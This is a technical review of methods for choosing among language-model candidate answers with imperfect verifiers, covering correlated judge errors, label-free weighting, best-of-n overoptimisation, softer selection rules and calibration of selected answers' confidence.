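| Verifiers | Error variance, ρ = 0 | Share of possible gain | Error variance, ρ = 0.5 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 71% | 1.00 | 71% |
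| 3 | 0.33 | 87% | 0.67 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 95% | 0.55 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.51 | 82% |

Averaging ten verifiers removes 90% of the error variance if their errors are independent, but if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, no number of verifiers can remove more than half. In general, m verifiers whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ are as informative as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ.

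Verifiers' errors can be so correlated that combining their votes adds little accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a developer would need labels to identify the best judge in advance. When all nine agreed on the main task, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

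Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since human annotators also disagreed on many of the items. But the panel was equivalent to only about 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task, choosing the better of two answers, is closer to best-of-n.

Stronger judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.18 and were equivalent to 3.75. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small one was only 0.07.

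But low correlation does not make up for low accuracy. A majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93.3% of the pairs, while a more independent mixture of eleven strong and weak judges was right on 91.5%. A developer should therefore look for verifiers that are accurate as well as different from each other, such as a strong judge and a set of tests.

### Asking one judge again, or asking about separate criteria

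Repeating one judge's assessment is the easiest way to get several scores, but the repeats share all of the judge's systematic errors. A majority vote over the repeats is more likely than a single assessment to give the judge's usual verdict, whether that verdict is right or wrong. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 77% of its comparisons of one pair. A majority of 15 independent comparisons will then be right 99% of the time. If it picks the right answer in only 40% of its comparisons of another pair, the majority will be right 21% of the time.

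This explains why Kwok and colleagues gained little accuracy by scoring each attempt sixteen times. They attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on the harder examples.

Judging an attempt on separate criteria can reduce some systematic errors, because a judge asked one broad question may focus on whatever stands out. Kwok and colleagues asked whether an attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. Combining the three criteria was more accurate than using any one alone.

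The full system used eight assessments on each criterion to choose among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. This raised success from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, choosing among attempts by three different models raised success from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. The system therefore captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified.

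### Weighting verifiers without labels

A plain average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Labelled answers would show which verifiers should get more weight, but *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights without labels.

One way to combine verifiers starts from an older statistical result. Each pass counts as 1 and each failure as −1. A verifier's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it passes and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Its skill is twice that average minus 1, so guessing has a skill of 0. If half of the answers are right and the verifiers' errors are unrelated, the covariance of any two verifiers' verdicts equals the product of their skills.

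Suppose the covariances are 0.48 for verifiers A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. The square of A's skill is then 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, or 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and its balanced accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C. If the share of right answers is unknown, it can be calculated from how groups of three verifiers vary together. The method also assumes more than half of the verifiers do better than guessing, since otherwise the same covariances could come from verifiers that are usually wrong.

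Real verifiers' errors are related, so FUSE adds further steps:

1. Turn each verifier's scores into passes and failures, choosing the thresholds that make the verdicts look as close to independent as possible by a measure that needs no labels.
2. Estimate each verifier's accuracy from the covariances.
3. Estimate the probability that each answer is right from every group of three verifiers, and average the results.
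4. Treat these probabilities as substitute labels to fit a weighted combination of the original scores, and return the answer it rates highest.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a plain average of the verifiers' scores:

| Questions | Answers written by | Random pick | Plain average | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
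| IMO Shortlist | Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 63.8% | 63.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, a difficult part of GPQA, the verifiers (up to 33) varied widely in quality, so weighting them helped a lot. On the IMO Shortlist's mathematics olympiad problems, the nine verifiers were similar in accuracy and nearly independent, so a plain average was already close to ideal.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, was the hardest test for the verifiers. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with at least one right answer among the 50 candidates, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. FUSE beat picking at random by 2.2 points. With 649 questions, FUSE's accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the lead could be partly due to chance.

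FUSE also can't identify an error that every verifier shares. If they all score neatly laid-out answers higher, their verdicts agree more often, and FUSE may wrongly count this agreement as evidence of accuracy. Its measure of independence can show that verdicts are related, but a good result doesn't prove that they are independent.

Weighting matters less when one verifier is much better than the rest. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, rejected candidates that failed basic checks, then ranked the rest by a weighted mixture of other scores. On 150 programming problems, the mixture selected programs that passed 65.6% of hidden tests for one model and 58.7% for another. Ranking only by the share of available tests passed gave 67.6% and 60.1%. Choosing the weights separately for each task was no better than equal weights, because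 the surviving candidates had very similar scores.

### Best-of-Majority

For questions with a short final answer, how often the model gives an answer is also evidence of whether it is correct. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) group candidates by final answer, discard answers whose share of the draws is below a threshold, and return the remaining answer with the highest average reward. They reason that a reward model was probably trained on few examples of rare answers, so its scores for them are less reliable.

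Discarding rare answers limits the error in the scores of those that remain. Suppose the reward model's squared error, averaged over the answers the generating model ordinarily produces, is ε². An answer with probability p contributes p times its own squared error to that average, so the error in its score can be at most ε/√p. If ε is 0.05 and quality ranges from 0 to 1, the score of an answer that appears once in ten draws can be wrong by at most 0.16. For an answer that appears once in 1,000 draws, the limit is 1.58, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole quality range.

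Let C be 1 divided by the probability of the right answer. Di and colleagues set the threshold at 3/(4C) and prove that, with enough draws, the expected loss in quality is at most

ε_right + a constant × ε√C,

where ε_right is the reward model's error on the right answer. (Their general version allows several answers to be submitted and shrinks the second term accordingly.) Extra draws do not weaken this guarantee, whereas the worst-case loss of ordinary best-of-n grows with n. Di and colleagues also prove that no other method can have a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant factors.

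The number of draws can be large. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the threshold is 7.5% and the theorem requires about 1,300 draws. A developer also has to guess the threshold, because the probability of the right answer is unknown.

In tests with Qwen3-4B on 2024 AIME problems, Best-of-Majority beat both majority voting and ordinary best-of-n at 200 or more draws. Its accuracy did not fall much by 2,000 draws, while ordinary best-of-n's tended to decline. The threshold in most of these tests was 0.5%, or ten copies of an answer among 2,000 draws.

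Best-of-Majority fails when the right answer is rarer than the threshold. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2%, it has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 draws, so a perfect verifier would nearly always find it. But its chance of appearing at least ten times is below 1%, so Best-of-Majority almost always discards it. More draws make this failure more likely, because the answer's share approaches 0.2%, which is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would keep the right answer but also let in more of the rare wrong answers that the filter is meant to remove. A common wrong answer that the reward model overrates passes the filter at either setting.

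## Setting the number of candidates and the strength of selection

The simplest way to limit the damage from a bad verifier is to draw fewer candidates. A developer can also draw many candidates but give the top score less influence over the choice. Both changes limit how strongly selection favours high scores, though they don't make the verifier more accurate. The best setting depends on how good the highest-scoring answers really are.

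### One turning point or several

It helps to replace each score with its percentile, u, among all the answers the model might give to the same question. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so this doesn't change which answer it selects. The selected answer's percentile averages n/(n + 1), which is the 50th for one candidate, about the 94th for 16 and about the 98.5th for 64.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about true quality as selection gets stronger. It says that quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That allows four shapes: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), or fall and then rise ("reward grokking"). The theorem has three main assumptions:

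- No two answers to a question have the same score, so the percentiles are spread evenly.
- True quality lies between fixed limits.
- Whenever selection gets stronger, a higher-scoring answer becomes more likely relative to a lower-scoring one.

Best-of-n meets the last condition, but the theorem is too broad. Suppose that for one question, the top 0.1% of scores belong to right answers, the rest of the top 10% to wrong ones, the next 40% to right ones and the bottom half to wrong ones. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000, so its accuracy changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

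Gui and colleagues prove a correct version. The curve of best-of-n quality against n has at most as many turning points as the curve of true quality against score percentile. So if true quality turns at most once across the percentiles, best-of-n quality turns at most once as n grows.

Suppose quality rises with verifier score up to the 90th percentile and falls above it. Once the expected loss from adding a candidate exceeds the expected gain, it does so at every larger n. An extra candidate matters only if it outscores the current winner. It moves the result past percentile u if the first n candidates are all below u and the new one is above it, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). Increasing n by one multiplies this probability by u, which is below 0.9 where quality is rising and above 0.9 where it is falling. The gains therefore shrink faster than the losses as n grows.

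The code-generation failures that Gui and colleagues found include two of the four shapes. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three other reward models, accuracy was highest with one candidate and 7.6 to 17.1 points lower at 32.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four answers to 48 + 37 + 26, where the wrong answer D has the highest score, the results are:

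| λ | Chance of returning D | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 36% | 55% |
| 10 | 55% | 44% |
| 20 | 75% | 25% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

A little selection helps here because it mostly avoids B, which is wrong and has a low score. Stronger selection increasingly favours D.

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. With μ = 15, it uses 16 candidates on average.

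Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates to approximate the rule with the highest average score for a given KL divergence. That rule reweights every possible answer by e^(λ × score), which nobody can calculate for a language model because it means summing over every possible text. Khalaf and colleagues show that Best-of-Poisson comes very close. When the scores are percentiles, it needs at most about 0.007 more KL divergence to reach the same average score. Its single setting, μ, can take any positive value. But it relies on the verifier's scores as much as best-of-n does, so true quality can still rise and then fall as μ grows.

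### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting at which stronger selection stops helping. It works with all three rules:

1. Collect answers that have both a verifier score and a true-quality label. The labels could come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Convert the scores to percentiles.
3. For a given setting, estimate how much average true quality would change if selection became slightly stronger.
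4. Search for the setting at which this change is zero, for example by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
5. Return that setting, rounded to a whole number for best-of-n.

For best-of-n, with Q(u) as the average true quality at percentile u, the equation is

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Suppose Q(u) = u − u²⁰/2. Quality rises with the score up to the 89th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the highest score. The equation becomes 1/(n + 1)² = 10/(n + 20)², which gives n = 7.8, so HedgeTune returns 8. Average quality is 0.48 with one candidate, 0.75 with eight and 0.60 with 64.

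The change is also zero at the bottom of a dip, and the curve may have more than one peak, so a developer should plot the whole curve as well. For best-of-n, the earlier method of counting groups of n candidates gives that curve directly, and the developer can read the best n from its highest point without solving an equation.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the approach on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set true quality equal to the verifier's score, except among the top-scoring answers, where quality fell as the score rose. Even when quality fell only among the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates.

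A more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. It treated scores from the reward model AlpacaRM as the true quality, and the verifiers were much smaller reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Khalaf and colleagues found the best settings by searching over possible values instead of using HedgeTune. Where quality rose and then fell, they found a good stopping point for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak without the later fall. Where a verifier's scores consistently disagreed with AlpacaRM's, the best λ was 0, which means not using the verifier.

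### Fewer candidates or softer selection

Limiting n and softening the choice seem to work about equally well. Gui and colleagues compared both with best-of-32 across 65 pairings of a task and a reward model. They limited n only where the top-scoring answers in the labelled half of the data were worse than average. The limit raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, and a soft rule based on ranks raised it by 0.68, a difference that chance could explain. In the six pairings that met this condition, both methods raised accuracy by about 9.2 points. Limiting n also takes less compute because the program draws fewer answers.

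The robot study by Khattar and colleagues tested softer selection with 75 candidates and four values of λ, each measured relative to the typical spread of the scores. The table gives the most successful value of λ for each faulty verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | λ | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft | Attempts with a violation, best-of-75 → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
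| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the same attempts were used to choose the best λ and to measure its benefit. Two of the soft rules beat the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-75 achieved with the perfect verifier. This may be partly due to chance. It may also be because the verifier simulates only five control steps, so even a perfectly accurate score for those steps is an imperfect guide to the whole task.

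Developers can also combine several scorers and tune the weight of each. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a method that adjusts these weights to raise the labelled quality of the selected answers. Khattar and colleagues used a similar method to reweight the robot's safety and progress scores. On the hardest tasks near a person, with the arm responding too strongly, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50. But over 57 tasks not used to fit the weights, the safe completion rate rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and with the arm responding too weakly, both safety and completion got worse.

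### Labels from the same kind of question

A turning point measured on one kind of question may be wrong for another, and changing the verifier's input can also move it. In tests by Gui and colleagues, the reward model Tulu did best with 4 candidates when it received only the answers, but with 64 when it also received the questions.

If the labels come from a judge that shares the verifier's biases, HedgeTune might find no turning point.

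Even with good labels, a single setting is a compromise between questions. Suppose that for half of the questions, the right answers are exactly those the verifier scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Best-of-n does best on these at n = 3, with 60% accuracy. For the other half, only the top-scoring 0.1% of answers are right, and accuracy reaches 63% at n = 1,000. If the developer can sample at most 1,000 candidates per question, the best single n gives 32% accuracy overall, while using the best n for each half gives 62%. As n grows, average accuracy rises, falls and then rises again, although accuracy on each half changes direction at most once.

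The developer therefore needs to group questions by something visible in advance, such as the subject or the type of task.

### Coverage and the cost of an overrated answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much quality any selection method must lose because of verifier error. Their answer depends on coverage, which describes how often the model writes the answers that an ideal selector would return. They measure coverage with C, the ideal selector's probability of returning an answer divided by the model's probability of writing it, averaged over the answers the selector returns. A larger C means worse coverage. If 20% of the model's answers are right and the ideal selector picks among them in proportion to how often the model writes them, C is 5.

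Let ε² be the verifier's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, with quality and scores between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any C of at least 16, there are cases with coverage no worse than C in which the method loses at least ε√C/4 compared with the ideal selector. For best-of-n with enough candidates, they prove that the loss is at most a constant times

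C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

Adding candidates reduces the first term because the set is more likely to include a good answer, but it increases the second because the set is also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

One overrated answer is enough to cause a loss of this size. Suppose the verifier correctly scores every answer but one, and those answers all have quality ε√n. The remaining answer has quality 0, but the verifier scores it just above the others, and the model generates it with probability 1/n. Its squared error is about ε²n, so it contributes about ε² to the average squared error. Best-of-n returns this answer whenever it draws it, which happens at least 63% of the time. With ε = 0.05, the average loss is 0.13 at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 100, although the verifier's average squared error is about the same in both cases.

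A well-chosen n balances the two terms, but Huang and colleagues prove that this is not always enough. In some cases with good coverage, best-of-n loses on the order of ε^(2/3) whatever n is, while the best possible method loses only on the order of ε.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. A setting β controls the strength, and a larger β makes the method more cautious:

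1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff that the scores exceed by β on average, counting any score below the cutoff as an excess of zero.
3. Go through a second batch of n candidates one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − cutoff)/(1 − cutoff), and reject any that score below the cutoff.
4. Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, return one more draw from the model without selection.

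For the four answers to 48 + 37 + 26, β = 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.48. A's score exceeds it by 0.26, C's by 0.21 and D's by 0.33, and B's falls below it. If the program keeps drawing from these four answers until it accepts one, it returns D 41% of the time and a right answer 59% of the time.

InferenceTimePessimism limits how much selection can favour any one answer. With β = 0.1 and many candidates, it returns any given answer at most 11 times as often as the model generates it. Suppose a worthless answer makes up 0.25% of the model's output and always gets the top score. Best-of-1,000 returns that answer 92% of the time, while InferenceTimePessimism returns it at most about 2.8% of the time, however many candidates are drawn.

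Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough for the chosen β, the loss is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which matches the limit for any method up to a constant. The formula does not include the number of candidates, n, so drawing more cannot push the loss above the guaranteed bound. Quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. Developers seldom know C or ε, so in practice they also have to tune β.

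Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism, using the best β, with best-of-8,192. They tested Phi-3-Mini on questions that included multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry problems from the MMLU benchmark. Each cell gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-8,192.

| Questions | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
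|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve cases, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because β was tuned and n was not. Huang and colleagues suggest the gaps are small because the answers are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to ideal for such tasks.

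### Whether the method is too cautious

*From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author (Adam Block) with the original paper, calls InferenceTimePessimism "overly conservative in practice" because it restrains all unusual answers equally, whether or not the verifier is likely to be wrong about them. For example, if the only right answer makes up 0.1% of the model's output, setting β = 0.1 limits its chance of being returned to 1.1%, even with a perfect verifier and a million candidates. Penalties on individual answers aim to restrain mainly those the verifier is likely to misjudge.

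A smaller β loosens the limit, but it requires more candidates and gives less protection. The results above suggest that tuning can remove most of the excess caution when the verifier is good. In the four cases where best-of-8,192 did better, it led by less than one point. But using one β for all questions has the same weakness as using one n.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects for each question, based on the highest scores among that question's candidates. If many candidates score close to the maximum, it moves towards the weights of InferenceTimePessimism, which grow linearly with the score. If top scores are rare, it moves towards the exponential weights of soft best-of-n. The paper found that InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early as the number of candidates grew. In tests with up to 1,024 candidates, Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks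 than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the later declines of best-of-n.

The method needs no labels for individual questions, but scores alone cannot show whether the top answers are good. Gui and colleagues tested a different measure based only on the spread of the top scores, and its predictions of where a limit on n would help were worse than chance. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 candidates and that the method has extra settings to tune.

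### Choosing n from a small labelled sample

Suppose a developer labels 64 candidates for each of 100 mathematics questions and 100 coding questions. The table shows best-of-n accuracy, averaged over groups of n candidates. The last column shows the difference from n = 32 over all 200 questions, with its standard error in brackets.

| n | Mathematics | Coding | All questions | Difference from n = 32 |
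|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% | −14.5 (2.8) |
| 4 | 62.0% | 58.0% | 60.0% | −4.5 (2.0) |
| 8 | 67.0% | 59.0% | 63.0% | −1.5 (1.4) |
| 16 | 71.0% | 57.0% | 64.0% | −0.5 (1.0) |
| 32 | 74.0% | 55.0% | 64.5% | – |
| 64 | 76.0% | 46.0% | 61.0% | −3.5 (1.7) |

Overall accuracy is highest at n = 32, but the lead over n = 16 is only half the standard error of the difference. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest n whose accuracy is less than one such standard error below the best. Here that is n = 16, which requires half as many candidates.

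The 64.5% is also likely to be too high, because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose n = 8, 16 and 32 are equally good, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1.2 points. The earlier figure for three equal options, 0.85 standard deviations, assumes independent errors. The errors here are correlated because every n was tested on the same questions, so the figure applies only to the part of the error that differs between settings. That part has a standard deviation of 1.2/√2, or 0.85 points, which makes the overstatement about 0.7 points. If the developer had used 200 different questions for each n, the standard error of each accuracy would be 3.4 points and the overstatement about 2.9. Using the same questions for every n makes the choice much more reliable.

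The overall figures combine two opposite trends. Accuracy on mathematics is still rising at n = 64, while accuracy on coding falls by 13 points between n = 8 and n = 64. If the standard error of that fall is 4 points, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between 4, 8 and 16 candidates on coding are too small to matter, and so is the last gain on mathematics if its standard error is 2.4 points. The developer could use 32 candidates for mathematics and 4 for coding, which gives an estimated accuracy of 66.0% with an average of 18 candidates, compared with 64.0% for 16 candidates on every question.

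The 66.0% comes from the same data that suggested the split, so the developer should test it on new questions with both settings fixed in advance. With 200 questions, the standard error would be about 3.3 points, which is small enough to reveal a serious mistake but too large to confirm a two-point gain. To confirm that, the developer should run both policies on the same new questions, probably many more than 200, and compare the results question by question.

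## Correcting the stated confidence of a selected answer

Choosing n well makes a system right more often, but someone who receives an answer also wants to know how likely it is to be right. Many verifiers give scores that look like probabilities. Such a verifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 85% of the answers it scores at 0.85 are right. Developers usually check this on answers sampled one at a time, so a verifier that passes can still be overconfident about the answers that best-of-n returns.

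### How selection changes the mix of questions

Selected answers tend to have scores that are too high. Calibration on single answers already corrects for these errors on average, because it measures how often answers with a given score are right. If all questions were alike, this correction would still hold after selection, as the ordinary posterior mean does. But a score of 0.85 is more likely to be too high on a hard question than on an easy one, and selection changes the share of 0.85 answers that come from hard questions, so the correction can be wrong for selected answers.

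In an invented example, half of the single answers that score 0.85 come from easy questions, where 98% of them are right. The other half come from hard questions, where 70% are right. Overall, 84% are right, so the score is well calibrated.

In best-of-n, an answer with a score of 0.85 wins only if every other candidate scores lower. Suppose each other candidate has a 45% chance of scoring below 0.85 on an easy question and a 94% chance on a hard one. With four candidates, an answer that scores 0.85 wins 9% of the time on an easy question (0.45³) and 83% of the time on a hard one (0.94³). Only a tenth of the winners with this score come from easy questions, and about 73% of them are right.

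| Candidates | Share of 0.85 winners from easy questions | Share of 0.85 winners that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 32% | 79% |
| 4 | 10% | 73% |
| 16 | almost 0% | 70% |

On easy questions, answers that score 0.85 mostly lose to higher-scoring answers, which are usually right too. Best-of-n can therefore make the returned answers more accurate overall while making a score of 0.85 less trustworthy.

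### The effect in 113 pairs of models

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a family of models that assign probabilities to the possible answers to a structured question, such as whether a solution is correct. When the 9-billion-parameter model gave single answers a confidence of 80% to 90%, 92% of them were right, so it was slightly underconfident. When it gave the same confidence to answers selected as the best of 32 candidates, 78% were right, so it was overconfident.

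They then tested nine verifiers, including ordinary chat models, on answers from various generators. The questions were mostly arithmetic word problems, with some other reasoning tasks. After a standard calibration on single answers, the selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 generator-verifier pairs at n = 16. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

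The change in the mix of questions probably explains much of this. Zhuang and colleagues used the average score of the competing candidates as a rough measure of how easy a question was. They then used this measure to divide the answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9 into three groups. In the hardest group, 75.6% of the answers were right, compared with 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% in the easiest.

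### A proposition on pool size

Zhuang and colleagues prove that adding candidates can never raise the accuracy of winners with a given score, under these assumptions:

- For a given question, the candidates and their scores are independent draws from one distribution, and no two scores tie.
- Among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are at least as likely to be right.
- Easier questions tend to produce higher scores.

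The proof generalizes the arithmetic in the invented example. Take a type of question and a score s, and let F be the chance that another candidate for such a question scores below s. Among winners with score s, the share from this type of question is proportional to

(its share among single answers with score s) × Fⁿ⁻¹.

Each extra candidate multiplies this by F again. Because F is smaller for easier questions, the winners with score s come increasingly from harder ones, where that score is less reliable. So if the verifier was calibrated on single answers, its winners are correct no more often than their scores imply.

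The second assumption can fail. Suppose a judge overrates every answer on an unfamiliar topic. Questions on that topic produce high scores but few right answers, so an answer that scores 0.85 among many high scores is less reliable than one with the same score that stands out. Selection would then make winners with that score more reliable rather than less. The three groups suggest that this was not the usual pattern for the 9-billion-parameter verifier, though Zhuang and colleagues say the assumption remains unproven.

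### Fitting confidence to selected answers

The remedy that Zhuang and colleagues propose is policy-aware calibration, where the policy is the rule that decides which answer the user sees. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates for each of many questions, score them, and select a winner exactly as the finished system would. Repeat this for several values of n.
2. Label each winner as right or wrong, and record its score, the average score of its candidates, and n.
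3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs are the winning score, the average score, n and log n, and the output is the chance that the winner is right.
4. Correct the result with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the predicted probability rises.
5. For a new question, report the corrected probability instead of the verifier's score.

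The average score helps identify what kind of question the winner came from. In the invented example with four candidates, a correction based only on the winning score would assign 73% confidence to every winner that scored 0.85. That figure is right on average, but some of these answers have a 98% chance of being right and others have a 70% chance. If the other candidates' scores indicate which questions are easy, the fitted confidence can separate the two groups. This is similar to shrinking a score towards the average for its own question, except that the adjustment is estimated from labels.

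Zhuang and colleagues also prove that, to stay accurate after selection, a confidence figure must be accurate given all the information the selection rule uses. If answers with a confidence of 73% are right 73% of the time for every possible value of that information, they will also be right 73% of the time in any group the rule uses it to select. Best-of-n uses all n scores, and their average only roughly summarizes them, so the method meets this condition approximately.

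The same problem affects systems that reason longer about a question, or pass it to a larger model, when confidence in the first answer is low. The new answers are to questions that were hard for the first model. For 11 of 12 models, answers produced by longer reasoning were less accurate than other answers with the same stated confidence. For these systems, Zhuang and colleagues group questions by the first answer's confidence and fit a separate correction within each group.

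The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. A positive figure means overconfidence.

| System | Calibrated on single answers | Policy-aware calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 2 to 32 candidates | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Longer reasoning for doubtful questions | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Larger model for doubtful questions | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
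| Selection, then longer reasoning | +2.1 to +7.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |

Across all 184 settings, the gaps originally ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 points, and policy-aware calibration reduced them to between −2.7 and +2.1. Each gap is an average, so overconfidence in one range of scores could cancel underconfidence in another. When Zhuang and colleagues fitted the correction on one collection of questions and used it on other datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. They warn that the correction may need refitting if the generator, the type of task or the number of candidates changes.

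Checking the corrected confidence takes many labels. If 78% of the winners in the 80% to 90% confidence range are right, a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. A developer can form many groups of n answers from one labelled pool, but winners for the same question are not independent evidence, so all the answers to a question should go into either the fitting data or the test data.

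### Certified acceptance thresholds

Some systems need a yes-or-no decision more than a probability. They accept an answer without further review if its score exceeds a threshold; otherwise, they send it to a person. The developer wants a guarantee that, for instance, at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong.

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studied such guarantees for seven small open models solving GSM8K problems. The main verifiers scored answers using either the probabilities that a model gave its own words ("confidence") or its internal activations (a "probe"). The standard procedure sorts labelled answers by score and considers up to 20 sets of top-scoring answers, from small to large. For each set, it uses the number of errors to calculate a pessimistic upper limit on the true error rate. It then sets the threshold to accept the largest set whose limit is below the target.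 If no set qualifies, it issues no certificate and the system accepts nothing.

The guarantee is that at most 10% of the labelled samples a developer might draw would lead to a false certificate. Dividing this 10% among 20 sets leaves 0.5% for each, so the test is strict. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the developer needs at least 51 top-scoring answers, all correct. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, the probability of getting 51 correct answers in a row would be 0.46%, just under the 0.5% limit. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, the developer needs about 195 accepted answers. Balaji had only 67 to 158 labelled problems per model, a realistic number when experts have to grade each answer.

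### Valid, but wrong when used

The procedure usually issued no certificate. When the target was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, it issued one in at most 10% of the samples for 15 of the 21 model-verifier pairs.

Issuing no certificate counts as a success under the guarantee, since a system that accepts no answers accepts no wrong ones. The guarantee therefore provides little information about the certificates that a developer receives. If the procedure may fail in a share δ of all samples and issues a certificate in a share P of them, up to δ/P of the issued certificates can be false. With δ at 10%, half of them could be false when P is 20%, and all of them could be false when P is 10% or less.

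Balaji simulated a case with 78 labelled answers, an ordinary error rate of 22% and a target of 11%. About four in every 1,000 samples led to a certificate, and about three of those four certificates were false. That is a false result in only 0.3% of samples, far below the permitted 10%, but a developer who received a certificate would probably have been misled. A typical false certificate missed the target only slightly, allowing an error rate of about 12%.

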